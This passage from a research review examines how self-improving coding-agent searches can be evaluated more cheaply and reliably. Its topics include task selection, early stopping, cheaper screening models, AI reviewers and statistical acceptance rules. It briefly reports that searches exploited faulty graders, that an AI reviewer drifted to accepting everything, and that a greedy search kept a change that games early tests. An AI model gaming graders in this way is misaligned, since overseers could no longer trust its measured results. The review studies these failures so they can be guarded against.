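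Few earlier runs were needed to choose the fixed subset. Choosing it from 14 runs on a single day gave an error of 1.41 points at 200 questions, compared with 1.40 using all 287 earlier runs. But 14 complete runs of SWE-bench Verified would take 7,000 single-task evaluations, nearly twice as many as the whole Darwin Gödel Machine search. Published leaderboard results would require no new runs, although they come from other agents. There is some evidence that results from other agents are good enough. Without refitting, the same subset predicted 299 runs of five other kinds of agent with an error of 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling.

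### Stopping a run early

Choosing fewer tasks doesn't make each run cheaper. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict during a run whether the agent will succeed, so that the system can stop the run early and record the predicted result. In one example, an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and then tested it for 22 more steps.

Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 finished runs by 75 agents on three benchmarks and trained two predictors on them, one for success and one for failure. Both are sets of small decision trees that take almost no time to run. Their inputs, updated after every step, include how often the agent has edited files, repeated itself or run into errors, along with the text it has read and written. On SWE-bench Verified, the inputs also include a comparison of the agent's work with the human fix. The system stops the run when either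 predictor's confidence passes a threshold. To test the system on unfamiliar agents, the researchers left each agent out of the training data in turn.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 1.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 63% | 4.1 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 23% | 0.9 points |
| TerminalBench, model new to the predictors | 0.85 | 35% | 3.2 points |
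| TerminalBench, scaffold new to the predictors | 0.85 | 18% | 2.0 points |

At the 0.95 threshold on SWE-bench Verified, the system stopped 35% of the runs and correctly predicted the outcome of 95% of them. For one agent attempting all 500 tasks, that means about 174 stopped runs and nine wrong results. About six of the nine are failures counted as successes, so scores are 0.8 points too high on average. The resulting ranking of the 16 agents correlated at 0.991 with the ranking from complete runs. Thirteen agents kept their places, and the correlation implies that one of the other three moved two places and the other two moved one place each.

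Early stopping saved 33% of the tokens read and 29% of the tokens written. These savings were somewhat larger than the saving in steps because the last steps of a run re-read the longest history. With a saving of 30%, a search could test a candidate on about 86 tasks with the tokens needed for 60 full runs. That would lower the standard error for an agent that solves 40% of tasks from 6.3 percentage points to 5.3. Early stopping saves much less than using fewer tasks, but a search can do both.

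The last two rows of the table show the system's main weakness for a scaffold search. At the same threshold, it saved half as much when the scaffold was new to the predictors as when the model was, and 69% of its predictions of success were correct instead of 82%. Shi and colleagues explain that the predictors depend heavily on the timing of a run, including when the agent edits, tests and submits, which the scaffold sets. Removing the features that describe this timing reduced the steps saved on SWE-bench Verified from 26% to 16%, while removing the comparison with the human fix reduced them only to 25%.

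A search over scaffolds changes how agents' runs unfold. The first change in the lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent made it retry after producing an empty patch. Predictors trained on agents that give up at that point could stop the run as a failure just before the retry, and the search would then reject one of its most useful changes. Shi and colleagues intend the method for comparing versions during development and advise complete runs for final scores.

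### Searching with a cheaper model

A search can also run its candidates on a cheap model and keep an expensive one for the finished agent. Earlier results are mixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent, evolved with GPT-5 mini, also did well with GPT-5, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent, evolved with o3-mini, gained almost nothing with stronger models.

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob and colleagues compared two searches for an agent that predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. GPT-5.5 modified the agents in both searches, but one used GPT-5.5 to review the papers and the other used the cheaper Nemotron 3 Ultra. When tested with GPT-5.5 on 100 new papers, the agent from the cheaper search was nearly as accurate as the agent from the other search. The cheaper search cost about one-thirteenth as much.

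The lower price per token explains only part of that factor. By Iacob and colleagues' conversion, the mixture of models costs 28% as much per token, which alone would make the search 3.6 times cheaper. The remaining factor of about 3.6 must come from the cheaper search using fewer tokens to find its chosen agent. This could easily be luck, because they ran only one search of each kind. They say they still need to test whether the saving holds for harder work such as coding and proofs.

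The value of screening with a cheap model depends on how closely candidates' success rates with it match their rates with the expensive model. Suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points with either model and a correlation of r between models. Scores from 60 runs with the expensive model correlate with the true rates for that model at about 0.62. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much, the same budget covers 600 runs. Those scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the true rates for the cheap model, but only 0.93 × r with those for the expensive one, so the cheap model is the better screen if r is above about 0.67.

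None of the searches described so far reports r. Zhang and colleagues tested only the first and best agents from their SWE-bench search with other models, which is too few to tell how well a cheap model would rank the rest. Testing 30 agents from a finished archive with both a cheap model and the model used in the search would give a rough estimate of r.

### A code reviewer as a second signal

The Red Queen Gödel Machine also uses a judge for coding, a code reviewer that the search improves alongside the coding agent. The reviewer reads the task and the agent's patch, then accepts or rejects the patch. The search counts these verdicts together with the benchmark's test results. Iacob and colleagues describe the reviewer as a cheap second opinion because, by default, it needs only one model query, while a test result requires a complete run by the agent. But the reviewer needs a patch to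 read, so it saves computation only when an agent has already produced one.

They compared this search with one that had no reviewer:

| Held-out tasks | With reviewer | Without reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (28 tasks) | 23 solved (82.1%) | 21 solved (75.0%) |
| Polyglot (166 tasks) | 119 solved (71.7%) | 116 solved (69.9%) |

Both leads are small enough that they could be due to chance. If the two agents disagreed on one task in five, the standard error of the gap would be more than two tasks on DeepSWE and almost six on Polyglot. The reviewer did not consistently save tokens either. On Polyglot, the search with a reviewer found its best agent with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, but on DeepSWE it needed 587 million blended tokens, compared with 429 million without a reviewer.

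Iacob and colleagues also checked the DeepSWE reviewers' verdicts against the test results. The search used eight reviewers in turn, starting with a very simple one. The first seven accepted nearly every patch, including at least 82% of those that failed the tests. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also rejected 65% of the correct ones. The search had already produced its best coding agent before this reviewer took over.

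The reviewers' verdicts can therefore have given the search very little information about which agents were better before it found the winner. If the lead on DeepSWE is real, it probably has another cause. In that search, 83% of the accepted code changes modified parts shared by the coder and the reviewer, or modified both, so work on the reviewer may also have improved the coder.

### Close relatives and moving targets

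The main objection to all these substitutes is that the evidence for them comes from agents that differ widely, while a search compares closely related ones. High rank correlations are easier to get when the agents differ more. Ndzomga and Asgari and colleagues used published results from many different models and scaffolds. The 16 agents in the SWE-bench part of EarlyEval share a scaffold and differ only in their language model, whereas a scaffold search keeps the model fixed and varies the scaffold.

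Prediction error matters more when the candidates' true rates are closer together. EarlyEval's errors on SWE-bench Verified average 0.8 points in the agents' favour, and that shared part cancels when a search compares candidates. The rest varies between agents with a standard deviation of roughly 1 point. If the candidates' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, prediction error accounts for about 4% of a measured lead, ignoring chance. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, as they might when a search starts from a strong agent, prediction error accounts for half. Related agents may share more of the error than unrelated ones, so more of it would cancel, but nobody has measured this.

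She and Lin provide the best evidence on related agents, since their runs come from successive versions of one agent. Those versions could differ in language model as well as tools and prompts, so some may have differed more than a parent and child in a scaffold search. The study also did not measure how often a subset would miss a version that had become worse, which is close to the decision required at a gate.

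The second part of the objection is that a search selects candidates for whatever the substitute rewards. None of the studies of task selection or early stopping tests this, because they all apply their methods to existing runs. In a live search, an agent that scores well because of a predictor's mistake has more children, and they may inherit the behaviour that caused the mistake. Zeng and colleagues found that their searches learned to exploit faulty graders in this way.

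The Red Queen Gödel Machine experiments do test it, though in paper writing rather than coding. When Iacob and colleagues kept the same AI reviewer throughout a search, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. Human reviewers had accepted half of the papers in the underlying dataset.

To correct this, they replace the reviewer during the search and reward its successors for rejecting AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, whereas a reviewer from an ordinary search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The correction lowered the reviewer's accuracy on human-written papers to 80%, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer.

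A simpler safeguard for a search that stops runs early is to let a random tenth of the runs it would have stopped continue to the end. In a search with 800 runs and EarlyEval's stopping rate, that is about 28 runs, and the search loses only a tenth of the saving. If the predictors are still 95% accurate, one or two of the 28 predictions should be wrong. Seven wrong predictions would suggest an error rate of about 25%, and the search could then retrain the predictors or turn them off.

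## How should a budget be split between guiding the search and choosing the winner?

An agent search uses scores to choose which agents to modify next and, at the end, which agent to return. An error in the final choice usually does more harm. Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks and another solves 47%. If the search modifies the weaker agent, a later modification can make up the difference, but if it returns the weaker agent, everyone who uses that agent loses the 3 percentage points. Rough scores might therefore be enough while the search runs, with part of the budget kept for careful tests at the end.

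Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* Their tasks are much simpler than repairing software. HotpotQA and HoVer require facts from several articles, DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage, and IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions. On each benchmark, they used 300 tasks to guide the search and choose the winner, and about 300 others to measure how good the winner was, so the final scores are free of the winner's curse.

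The experiments used two search frameworks, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve. Each search started from the same program, proposed 80 new scaffolds, and was run three times with different random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the scaffolds, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, ran them at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers.

### EvalAlloc step by step

Their method, EvalAlloc, works as follows:

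1. The first 10 working scaffolds attempt all 300 search tasks.
2. From these results, the system picks the 54 tasks that best separate the scaffolds. They form a fixed core.
3. Every later scaffold attempts 60 tasks, made up of the core and six more that the system chooses for that scaffold.
4. A statistical model predicts the scaffold's results on the other 240 tasks. The framework receives the estimated full score and chooses parents in its usual way.
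5. After the last proposal, successive halving picks the winner from all the working scaffolds. They attempt 30, 60, 120 and finally all 300 tasks, while their number falls to 30, then 15, then 8, then 1. The system reuses every result from the search and runs only the missing tests.

A task separates scaffolds best when about half of them solve it. If p is the share that solve a task, the system rates the task by

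4 × (mean of p(1 − p) − 2 × standard deviation of p(1 − p)),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the values of p that are plausible given the results so far. A task that five of the 10 warm-up scaffolds solved gets a rating of 0.73. One that three solved gets 0.47, and one that a single scaffold solved gets 0.03.

A raw score on such tasks can be misleading because they may be harder than the benchmark as a whole. Suppose a scaffold solves 27 of its 60 tasks (45%), and the model predicts that it would solve 65% of the other 240. Its estimated full score is (27 + 156) / 300, or 61%, which the search can compare with the full scores of the first 10 scaffolds.

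The model is a form of item response theory that describes each scaffold by several abilities. Its task difficulties stay fixed after the warm-up, so estimates for the 15th and 75th proposals are on the same scale. But these difficulties come from only 10 early scaffolds, so they may be inaccurate for tasks that only later scaffolds can solve.

If all 80 proposals work, the search stage costs

(10 × 300 + 70 × 60) / (80 × 300) = 30%

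of full evaluation. Halving 80 scaffolds from scratch on this schedule would take 5,640 runs, or another 23.5%. Reusing earlier results reduced that to about 16% in the ShinkaEvolve experiments.

### Six strategies compared

Luo and colleagues compared EvalAlloc with five alternatives:

- "No evaluation" returns the last working scaffold.
- "Halving only" gives the search no scores, then applies successive halving to everything it produced.
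- "Random half" tests each scaffold on a random 150 tasks.
- "Cascade" starts with 60 tasks and runs the rest for scaffolds that reach a top-quarter threshold.
- "Full" tests every scaffold on all 300.

The table shows the average test score across the four benchmarks, from 0 to 1, and the cost as a share of what it would cost to test every proposal on every task.

| Strategy | ShinkaEvolve score | ShinkaEvolve cost | AdaEvolve score | AdaEvolve cost |
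|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0.504 | 0% | 0.591 | 0% |
| Halving only | 0.678 | 22.0% | 0.640 | 23.1% |
| Random half | 0.691 | 42.4% | 0.689 | 49.3% |
| Cascade | 0.695 | 46.6% | 0.701 | 56.0% |
| Full | 0.697 | 84.4% | 0.709 | 99.2% |
| EvalAlloc | 0.708 | 43.8% | 0.723 | 46.4% |

Full evaluation used less than 100% of its budget on ShinkaEvolve because testing broken programs used none of it and the framework does not replace those programs. EvalAlloc used about half as many runs as full evaluation on each framework.

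EvalAlloc's lead over full evaluation is small, averaging 1.2 points over the two frameworks, and the published variation between seeds implies a standard error of about the same size. EvalAlloc came out ahead in all eight pairings of a benchmark with a framework, which would happen once in 256 times if each were a coin toss. But a real advantage would be hard to explain, because its last round chooses between finalists by their results on all 300 tasks, just as full evaluation does. The advantage would have to come from rougher scores steering the search better. It is more plausible that halving the number of runs did little or no harm.

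The lead over the random half is clearer, at 2.5 points, or about two standard errors. The lead over halving without search feedback is 5.7 points, or nearly four standard errors.

The cascade used more evaluation than its design suggests. If a quarter of the scaffolds had gone on to the full test, it would have used 40% of the evaluation needed to test every scaffold in full. On AdaEvolve it used 56.0%, which means that about 45% of the scaffolds went on. The cause is probably the same as in asynchronous halving, where too many new candidates qualify because they compete with older, weaker ones.

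### How much each use contributes

In one variant of EvalAlloc, Luo and colleagues left out the final tests and returned the scaffold with the best estimated score. Together with the main results, this gives all four combinations of guidance and final testing on ShinkaEvolve:

| | No final tests | Successive halving at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No scores during the search | 0.504 (0% cost) | 0.678 (22.0%) |
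| EvalAlloc's rough scores | 0.691 (27.4%) | 0.708 (43.8%) |

Testing during the search and final testing each achieve most of the improvement on their own. One reason is that scores from the search can also be used to choose the winner, so the 0.691 reflects both guiding the search and choosing the winner. The starting score of 0.504 is also unusually low. On HotpotQA, the three searches without evaluation averaged 0.463 with a standard deviation of 0.401, which is consistent with two scaffolds scoring about 0.70 and one scoring zero. Final testing helps partly by avoiding the return of a broken program, which takes only a handful of tasks.

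Guidance mattered more on AdaEvolve, where EvalAlloc beat halving alone by 8.3 points, compared with 3.1 on ShinkaEvolve. The smaller gap on ShinkaEvolve is consistent with the results of Gideoni and colleagues, who compared it with a simple baseline on nine mathematical problems. The baseline builds each generation on a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and keeps the best program at the end. With the same $20 budget, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. But a computer can score those programs exactly, so choosing the winner is easy.

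*JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) separates the two uses in another way. Teng, Cai and An evolved programs that shop on WebShop, a simulated online store. The search could not see the true rewards, so an AI judge scored the programs. They compared a judge that used fixed criteria to one they had improved on other shopping tasks. Starting from a simple program, the search ended with an average reward of 0.697 with the fixed judge and 0.780 with the improved one. They then checked the true rewards of every program the searches had produced. Choosing the best program from the fixed judge's search would have raised its result by only 0.008, about a tenth of the gap, so the rest of the gap came from the improved judge's search producing better programs.

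When the searches started from a program that was already good, the gap was 0.036, and perfect selection would have closed 0.020 of it, more than half. This fits the idea that choosing well matters more once improvements are small. However, with five searches per judge, this second gap is only about one standard error.

### Which tasks should guide the search?

Luo and colleagues also replayed 24 finished searches in which every scaffold had attempted all 300 tasks, keeping the same scaffolds but giving the evaluator full results for only the first 10 and 60 results for each later one. They then checked how often it correctly ordered close pairs, meaning scaffolds whose full scores differed by at most 3 points. The last column shows how far the 10 scaffolds it ranked highest fell short of the true 10 best so far.

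| Tasks and scoring | Close pairs in the right order | Shortfall of its top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same informative tasks, model estimate | 73.2% | 0.43 points |
| Same informative tasks, raw score | 69.8% | 1.02 points |
| Different informative tasks, model estimate | 67.4% | 0.56 points |
| Same random tasks, model estimate | 64.9% | 0.71 points |
| Different random tasks, model estimate | 62.6% | 0.78 points |

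Testing scaffolds on the same tasks allows paired comparisons, which helped more with informative tasks than with random ones. Ranking by raw score produced the worst top 10 because it mixed results on harder tasks with the full results of the first 10 scaffolds.

Even with randomly chosen tasks, the top 10 loses less than a point, which helps to explain why rough scores are good enough to guide a search. The replays probably make all the methods look better than they are, though, because the 60 tasks are among the 300 used to determine the right answer. The replays also cannot show how a search would have developed if it had acted on the rougher scores.

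New searches on ShinkaEvolve gave less certain results. Replacing the informative tasks with random ones lowered the average test score by 2.9 points, or about two standard errors. Removing the statistical model lowered it by 1.2 points, which is well within the noise, and scores on two of the four benchmarks rose. The variant with random tasks also scored 1.2 points below the random-half strategy, which has no final tests. Either a fixed random set guides a search poorly or differences of this size mean little.

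Choosing informative tasks may work less well for coding agents. With the temperature at zero, a task that half the scaffolds solve probably distinguishes them. But a coding agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a task may have a 50% success rate because every agent has an even chance of solving it. The formula would rate that task highly even though it cannot distinguish the agents.

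*Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) introduces HarnessLens, which tests each change on tasks related to the behaviour it is meant to alter, rather than on a shared core. The paper reports average gains of 7.6% to 13.6% across three scaffolds and four benchmarks. When Zeng and colleagues ran HarnessLens on three benchmarks of their own choice, it returned the unchanged starting scaffold in 47 of 71 searches, and its average gain never exceeded 3.2 points. Testing a change on the tasks it should affect makes its effect easier to detect, but makes unrelated changes harder to compare.

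### How much to spend at each stage

On ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc spent 27.4% of the full cost during the search and 16.4% on the final choice, roughly a five-to-three split. Luo and colleagues varied the amounts to see how much the split matters.

On DROP, a planned search budget of 30% of full evaluation gave the best average among budgets from 20% to 40%, but 20% did about as well and 40% brought no consistent gain. With the search budget fixed, changing the number of early scaffolds that were fully tested made no difference larger than the variation between seeds. For the final choice, testing only the 30 scaffolds with the best estimates captured most of the benefit of starting with all of them.

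These results do not identify the best split, but they suggest that missing it by a moderate amount does little harm. Most of the improvement in candidates came early in the search. That might justify spending less on guidance later, but none of the experiments tested a guidance budget that declines over time.

On ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used an average of 52% of full evaluation's runs per benchmark, but 65% of its tokens. EvalAlloc concentrates its tests on better scaffolds, which tended to use more tokens per task, and on the most informative tasks, which tended to use about a tenth more. On AdaEvolve, it used 47% of the runs and 45% of the tokens, but one full-evaluation search that used unusually many tokens influenced that comparison.

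A 56% saving would still leave a coding search expensive. EvalAlloc used an average of about 131 runs per proposal on ShinkaEvolve. The original Darwin Gödel Machine search used about 46, and a Huxley-Gödel Machine search with 800 runs uses 14 or 15. Applying EvalAlloc's search stage to 80 agents and all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would take 12,000 runs, or about $70,000 at the original price. Coding searches already use much less testing than these experiments covered, so the finding that half the tests are enough does not show whether they test too little.

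### Can coding agents improve without scores?

None of the coding-agent searches described so far has tried EvalAlloc, but several experiments bear on whether such searches need benchmark scores for guidance.

Ren and colleagues use none in their method, which they call ELITE. In each generation, a language model proposes seven changes to the same parent and builds each one separately. Automatic checks remove programs that do not work. The model then reads the remaining programs and combines compatible changes into one new agent. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

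| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE variant that keeps the best-scoring child | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

The first three searches ran three times each and the variant ran once. The two Gödel machines used the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide the search and to measure the result, so the winner's curse inflates their scores on that benchmark. On the other benchmarks, their average gains were close to zero. ELITE leads the Huxley-Gödel Machine by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the reported percentages suggest that each agent was tested on only about 50 tasks, so the lead is probably one or two standard errors.

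These searches could make large gains without scores, but they had to check whether each agent worked. Without the automatic checks, ELITE's agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, no better than the starting agent. In the first generation where one search succeeded in producing a new agent, six of the seven changes led to scores between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh led to a score of 3.3%. Avoiding the seventh mattered far more than ranking the other six, and a test of 10 tasks would almost certainly have identified it.

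This is consistent with the poor results of unguided search in the EvalAlloc experiments, because ELITE replaces scores with a careful reading of the code. Replacing scores can fail, as it did in one search where Ren and colleagues had a language model compare the seven children in pairs and kept the one it preferred. The final agent did well on SWE-bench Pro, with 85.0%, but fell to 46.0% on Polyglot.

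Final tests would catch some of these failures. The ELITE search with published progress produced five new agents in ten generations, two of them worse than their parents. Testing those five and the starting agent on 60 tasks each would take 360 runs, or about $20 at 6 cents per run. Even with the $8 search included, the total would be lower than the $45 Darwin Gödel Machine rerun.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) also removed benchmark tasks from the search. Its agents learn from records of earlier attempts at self-modification, including failed edits and tool errors. The paper compares this method with two searches guided by 10 SWE-bench tasks. With DeepSeek models, both final SelfSearch agents solved 96 of 110 other SWE-bench Verified tasks. The better guided search produced an agent that solved 95, and that search cost $7.90, compared with $4.03 for SelfSearch. With GPT models,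 the two SelfSearch agents solved 86 and 83 tasks, and the agents from the guided searches solved 85 and 84.

We can learn little from the comparison about the value of good feedback, because 10 tasks provide so little of it. With 10 tasks, the measured score of an agent that solves 80% of tasks has a standard error of nearly 13 points. Better feedback did help in the searches where Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 runs per task.

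Fu and colleagues combine the two approaches. A language model compares the code of each new agent with that of up to 10 leading ones, and these comparisons influence the choice of parents before any benchmark results arrive. The most promising agents are then tested first. Ten comparisons cost 44 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. After 30 modifications, their search reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, and three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% after 80 modifications. But Fu and colleagues also used a newer model to modify the agents, which could account for the difference.

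### Other ways to spend the money

Luo and colleagues stopped every search at 80 proposals, so EvalAlloc never used its savings to make more. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different method despite the similar name, did use its savings this way. A language model reads each proposal and decides whether to test it fully, test it partly or discard it, following written guidance that it revises as results arrive. The system also tests a random 30% of the proposals it would have rejected, to check for mistakes.

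One search for scaffolds that solve AIME mathematics questions considered 124 proposals with only 75 full evaluations. Over five searches, the average final score was 12.0% higher than with ShinkaEvolve for the same number of full evaluations. Those scores come from the same 30 questions that guided the search, so the winner's curse affects them. The initial guidance drew on 50 results from earlier searches, which the reported cost does not include.

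Another option is to skip the search and let an existing agent make several attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. The starting scaffold averaged 68.2%. Five attempts per task, with the model selecting the final answer, reached 72.3%. A scaffold evolved for five rounds without access to the tests scored 67.4%.

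When the tests were available, the evolved scaffolds averaged 69.7% on a single attempt, against 67.6% for the starting scaffold. Five attempts reached 82.0%, but only by using the tests to pick out a successful attempt, which is rarely possible when the agent does real work. The search was also short, at five rounds. Repeated attempts multiply the cost of every use, while a search is paid for once, so extra attempts may well be the better use of the budget for an agent that will do only a few hundred tasks.

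## When is the evidence strong enough to accept a modification?

Many self-improving systems keep a single current agent, usually called the incumbent. They test a modified version and either make it the new incumbent or discard it. The most common rule is greedy, which means accepting any candidate that scores higher. A wrong decision affects everything that follows, because later changes build on the incumbent. The Darwin Gödel Machine postpones this decision by keeping nearly every working agent available in an archive and selecting a winner only at the end.

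Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe a greedy search that changed a programming agent's instructions so that the agent would stop once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose and two fell. The average share of tests passed rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the search accepted the change. On 300 other problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. All later agents inherit such an instruction unless another change removes it.

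Luck can also make a greedy search too strict. If an incumbent with a true solve rate of 40% happens to solve 30 of the search's 60 tasks, the search will usually reject a candidate with a true rate of 45%. The candidate it finally accepts will probably have been lucky too. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this lock-in.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that an archive can also overfit because it still selects on measured scores, so preserving alternative lineages gives only partial protection.

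### How high should the threshold be?

Hu and Tang model one round of a search with a single incumbent. A language model writes several changes, and the system tests all of them on the same tasks. For each candidate,

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

The shared error comes from the incumbent's good or bad luck on those tasks, so it is the same for every candidate. The true gains have an average of μ, which is negative if most proposals do harm, and a standard deviation of s. If the candidates' errors are independent and each measured gain has a standard error of e, the best threshold for a single decision is

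−μ × e² / s².

For example, suppose the average proposal lowers the score by 3 points, the true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the candidate and incumbent disagree on one task in five. On 60 tasks, e is about 5.8 points and the threshold is 4 points, so the candidate should lead by at least three tasks. A greedy rule accepts a lead of one. By this formula, greedy acceptance is best only if the average proposal has no effect.

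A threshold of zero accepts some changes that do real damage. A change that lowers the true rate by one standard error still passes about one time in six, and when it does, it appears on average to raise the rate by about half a standard error.

The formula assumes new tasks in every round. Most systems reuse the same tasks, so an incumbent that scored well on them by luck keeps that advantage over every later candidate.

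### Four rules in complete searches

To test the model, Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by the kind of answer they need (the TREC benchmark), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They measured the real gains on another 600 questions per benchmark. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the incumbent.

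They wrote down their hypotheses before running the main study, which compared four rules:

- Greedy acceptance takes the best of four proposals if it beats the incumbent.
- A paired test requires the best proposal to win significantly more of the disagreements, at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm chooses the best proposal on half of the tasks and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
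- A calibrated threshold uses estimates of μ and s from earlier pilot runs.

These totals add up their results for each rule over four combinations of model and benchmark, with eight searches each. The gains are averages in percentage points on the held-out questions.

| Rule | Accepted (16 tasks) | Harmful (16 tasks) | Gain (16 tasks) | Accepted (64 tasks) | Harmful (64 tasks) | Gain (64 tasks) |
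|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.1 | 111 | 34 | 9.3 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.5 | 60 | 16 | 8.6 |
| Calibrated threshold | 50 | 15 | 5.0 | 82 | 25 | 8.1 |
| Paired test | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 28 | 5 | 7.7 |

"Harmful" means that held-out accuracy fell. That measurement has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, so some of these changes may have been harmless.

No other rule did better than greedy over whole searches, even though more than a quarter of the changes greedy accepted were harmful. Its lead over select-then-confirm and the calibrated threshold could be due to chance. With 16 tasks, the paired test accepted three changes in 32 searches and clearly missed real gains. With 64 tasks, it came within 1.6 points of greedy, so much of the disadvantage of a strict rule came from having too few tasks.

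For single decisions on 16 new tasks, the calibrated threshold beat the greedy rule by 0.77 points per decision. Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared in complete searches. With 16 reused tasks, the incumbent's score was 7.6 points too high in the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high in the last ten. Later candidates had to beat this inflated score, which acted as an unintended threshold for the greedy rule.

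In a small test with 64 tasks, Hu and Tang replaced the tasks every round. The greedy search then accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This fits the explanation, but they ran only three searches of each kind. It is also unclear how much improvement the search loses to lock-in. In searches with 256 tasks, about 14% of late candidates seemed better by less than 1.8 points, and the search accepted almost none of them. Those gains were within one standard error of zero, so they may not have been real.

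The most reliable result is that, at the end of the greedy searches, the incumbent's score overstated its held-out accuracy, by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the measured score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves a pool of instructions instead of a single incumbent. When it started from good instructions and used 16 validation tasks, GEPA's reported gains were 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. With 256 tasks, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, against real gains of 0.8 and 1.9. The small validation set made the reported gains far less accurate but did not clearly make the final instructions worse. One likely reason is that smaller tests let GEPA try about ten times as many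 instructions on the same budget.

The study recommends reporting held-out gains with their uncertainty and does not recommend any of the stricter rules as a general remedy. Testing the first and last incumbents on 64 unused tasks takes 128 runs, about a tenth as many as a search with 16 tasks. This removes the average bias and cuts the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm small gains. The study covered only instructions, so its results may not carry over to agents that rewrite their own code.

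### Testing by betting

A search can get stronger evidence from a betting test. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each task where the two agents disagree. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes staking half of the current wealth each time, so a win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The search accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20.

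If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. Statisticians call this wealth an e-value. The search can check it after every task and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee, unlike with an ordinary significance test.

The test requires a large lead. Eight straight wins are enough, but each loss takes almost two more wins to offset. If two agents disagree on 12 of 60 tasks, the candidate will usually need to win 11 of those 12, a lead of nearly 17 percentage points over all 60 tasks.

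Shawn hid one very harmful instruction in an agent's prompt, so that removing it would produce a large gain. Over five searches with each of two models, the greedy rule accepted about three changes per search, and 30% to 42% of those changes did not improve results on separate questions. The betting test accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well. When the hidden instruction was milder, the agent gained 14 points under the betting test and 18 under the greedy rule.

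This guarantee applies to one decision at a time. If a search tests 40 useless changes and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limit the chance of even one wrong acceptance in the whole search. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it. The original Gödel machine required a proof before each change. Their system requires a statistical test, and it works in this order:

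1. The system proposes changes freely and may screen them with cheap tests.
2. It picks a candidate and fixes the candidate's code, the scoring rule and the confirmation test.
3. It sets aside part of the total error allowance before seeing any confirmation results.
4. It compares the candidate with the incumbent on newly drawn tasks and accepts the candidate only if the test passes.

Every confirmation attempt uses up part of the allowance, even if the system then rejects the candidate. With a total allowance δ, one suitable share for attempt k is

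δ / (k(k + 1)).

These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the search runs. The table below shows them for an allowance of 5%. The last column applies to a simpler alternative, a one-time binomial test, when the agents disagree on 20 tasks.

| Attempt | Share of the 5% | Wealth needed | Wins needed out of 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 16 |
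| 3 | 0.42% | 240 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 18 |

If the first five attempts all lead to acceptances, the chance that at least one of the five changes is not an improvement is at most 4.2%, which is the amount of the allowance those attempts use.

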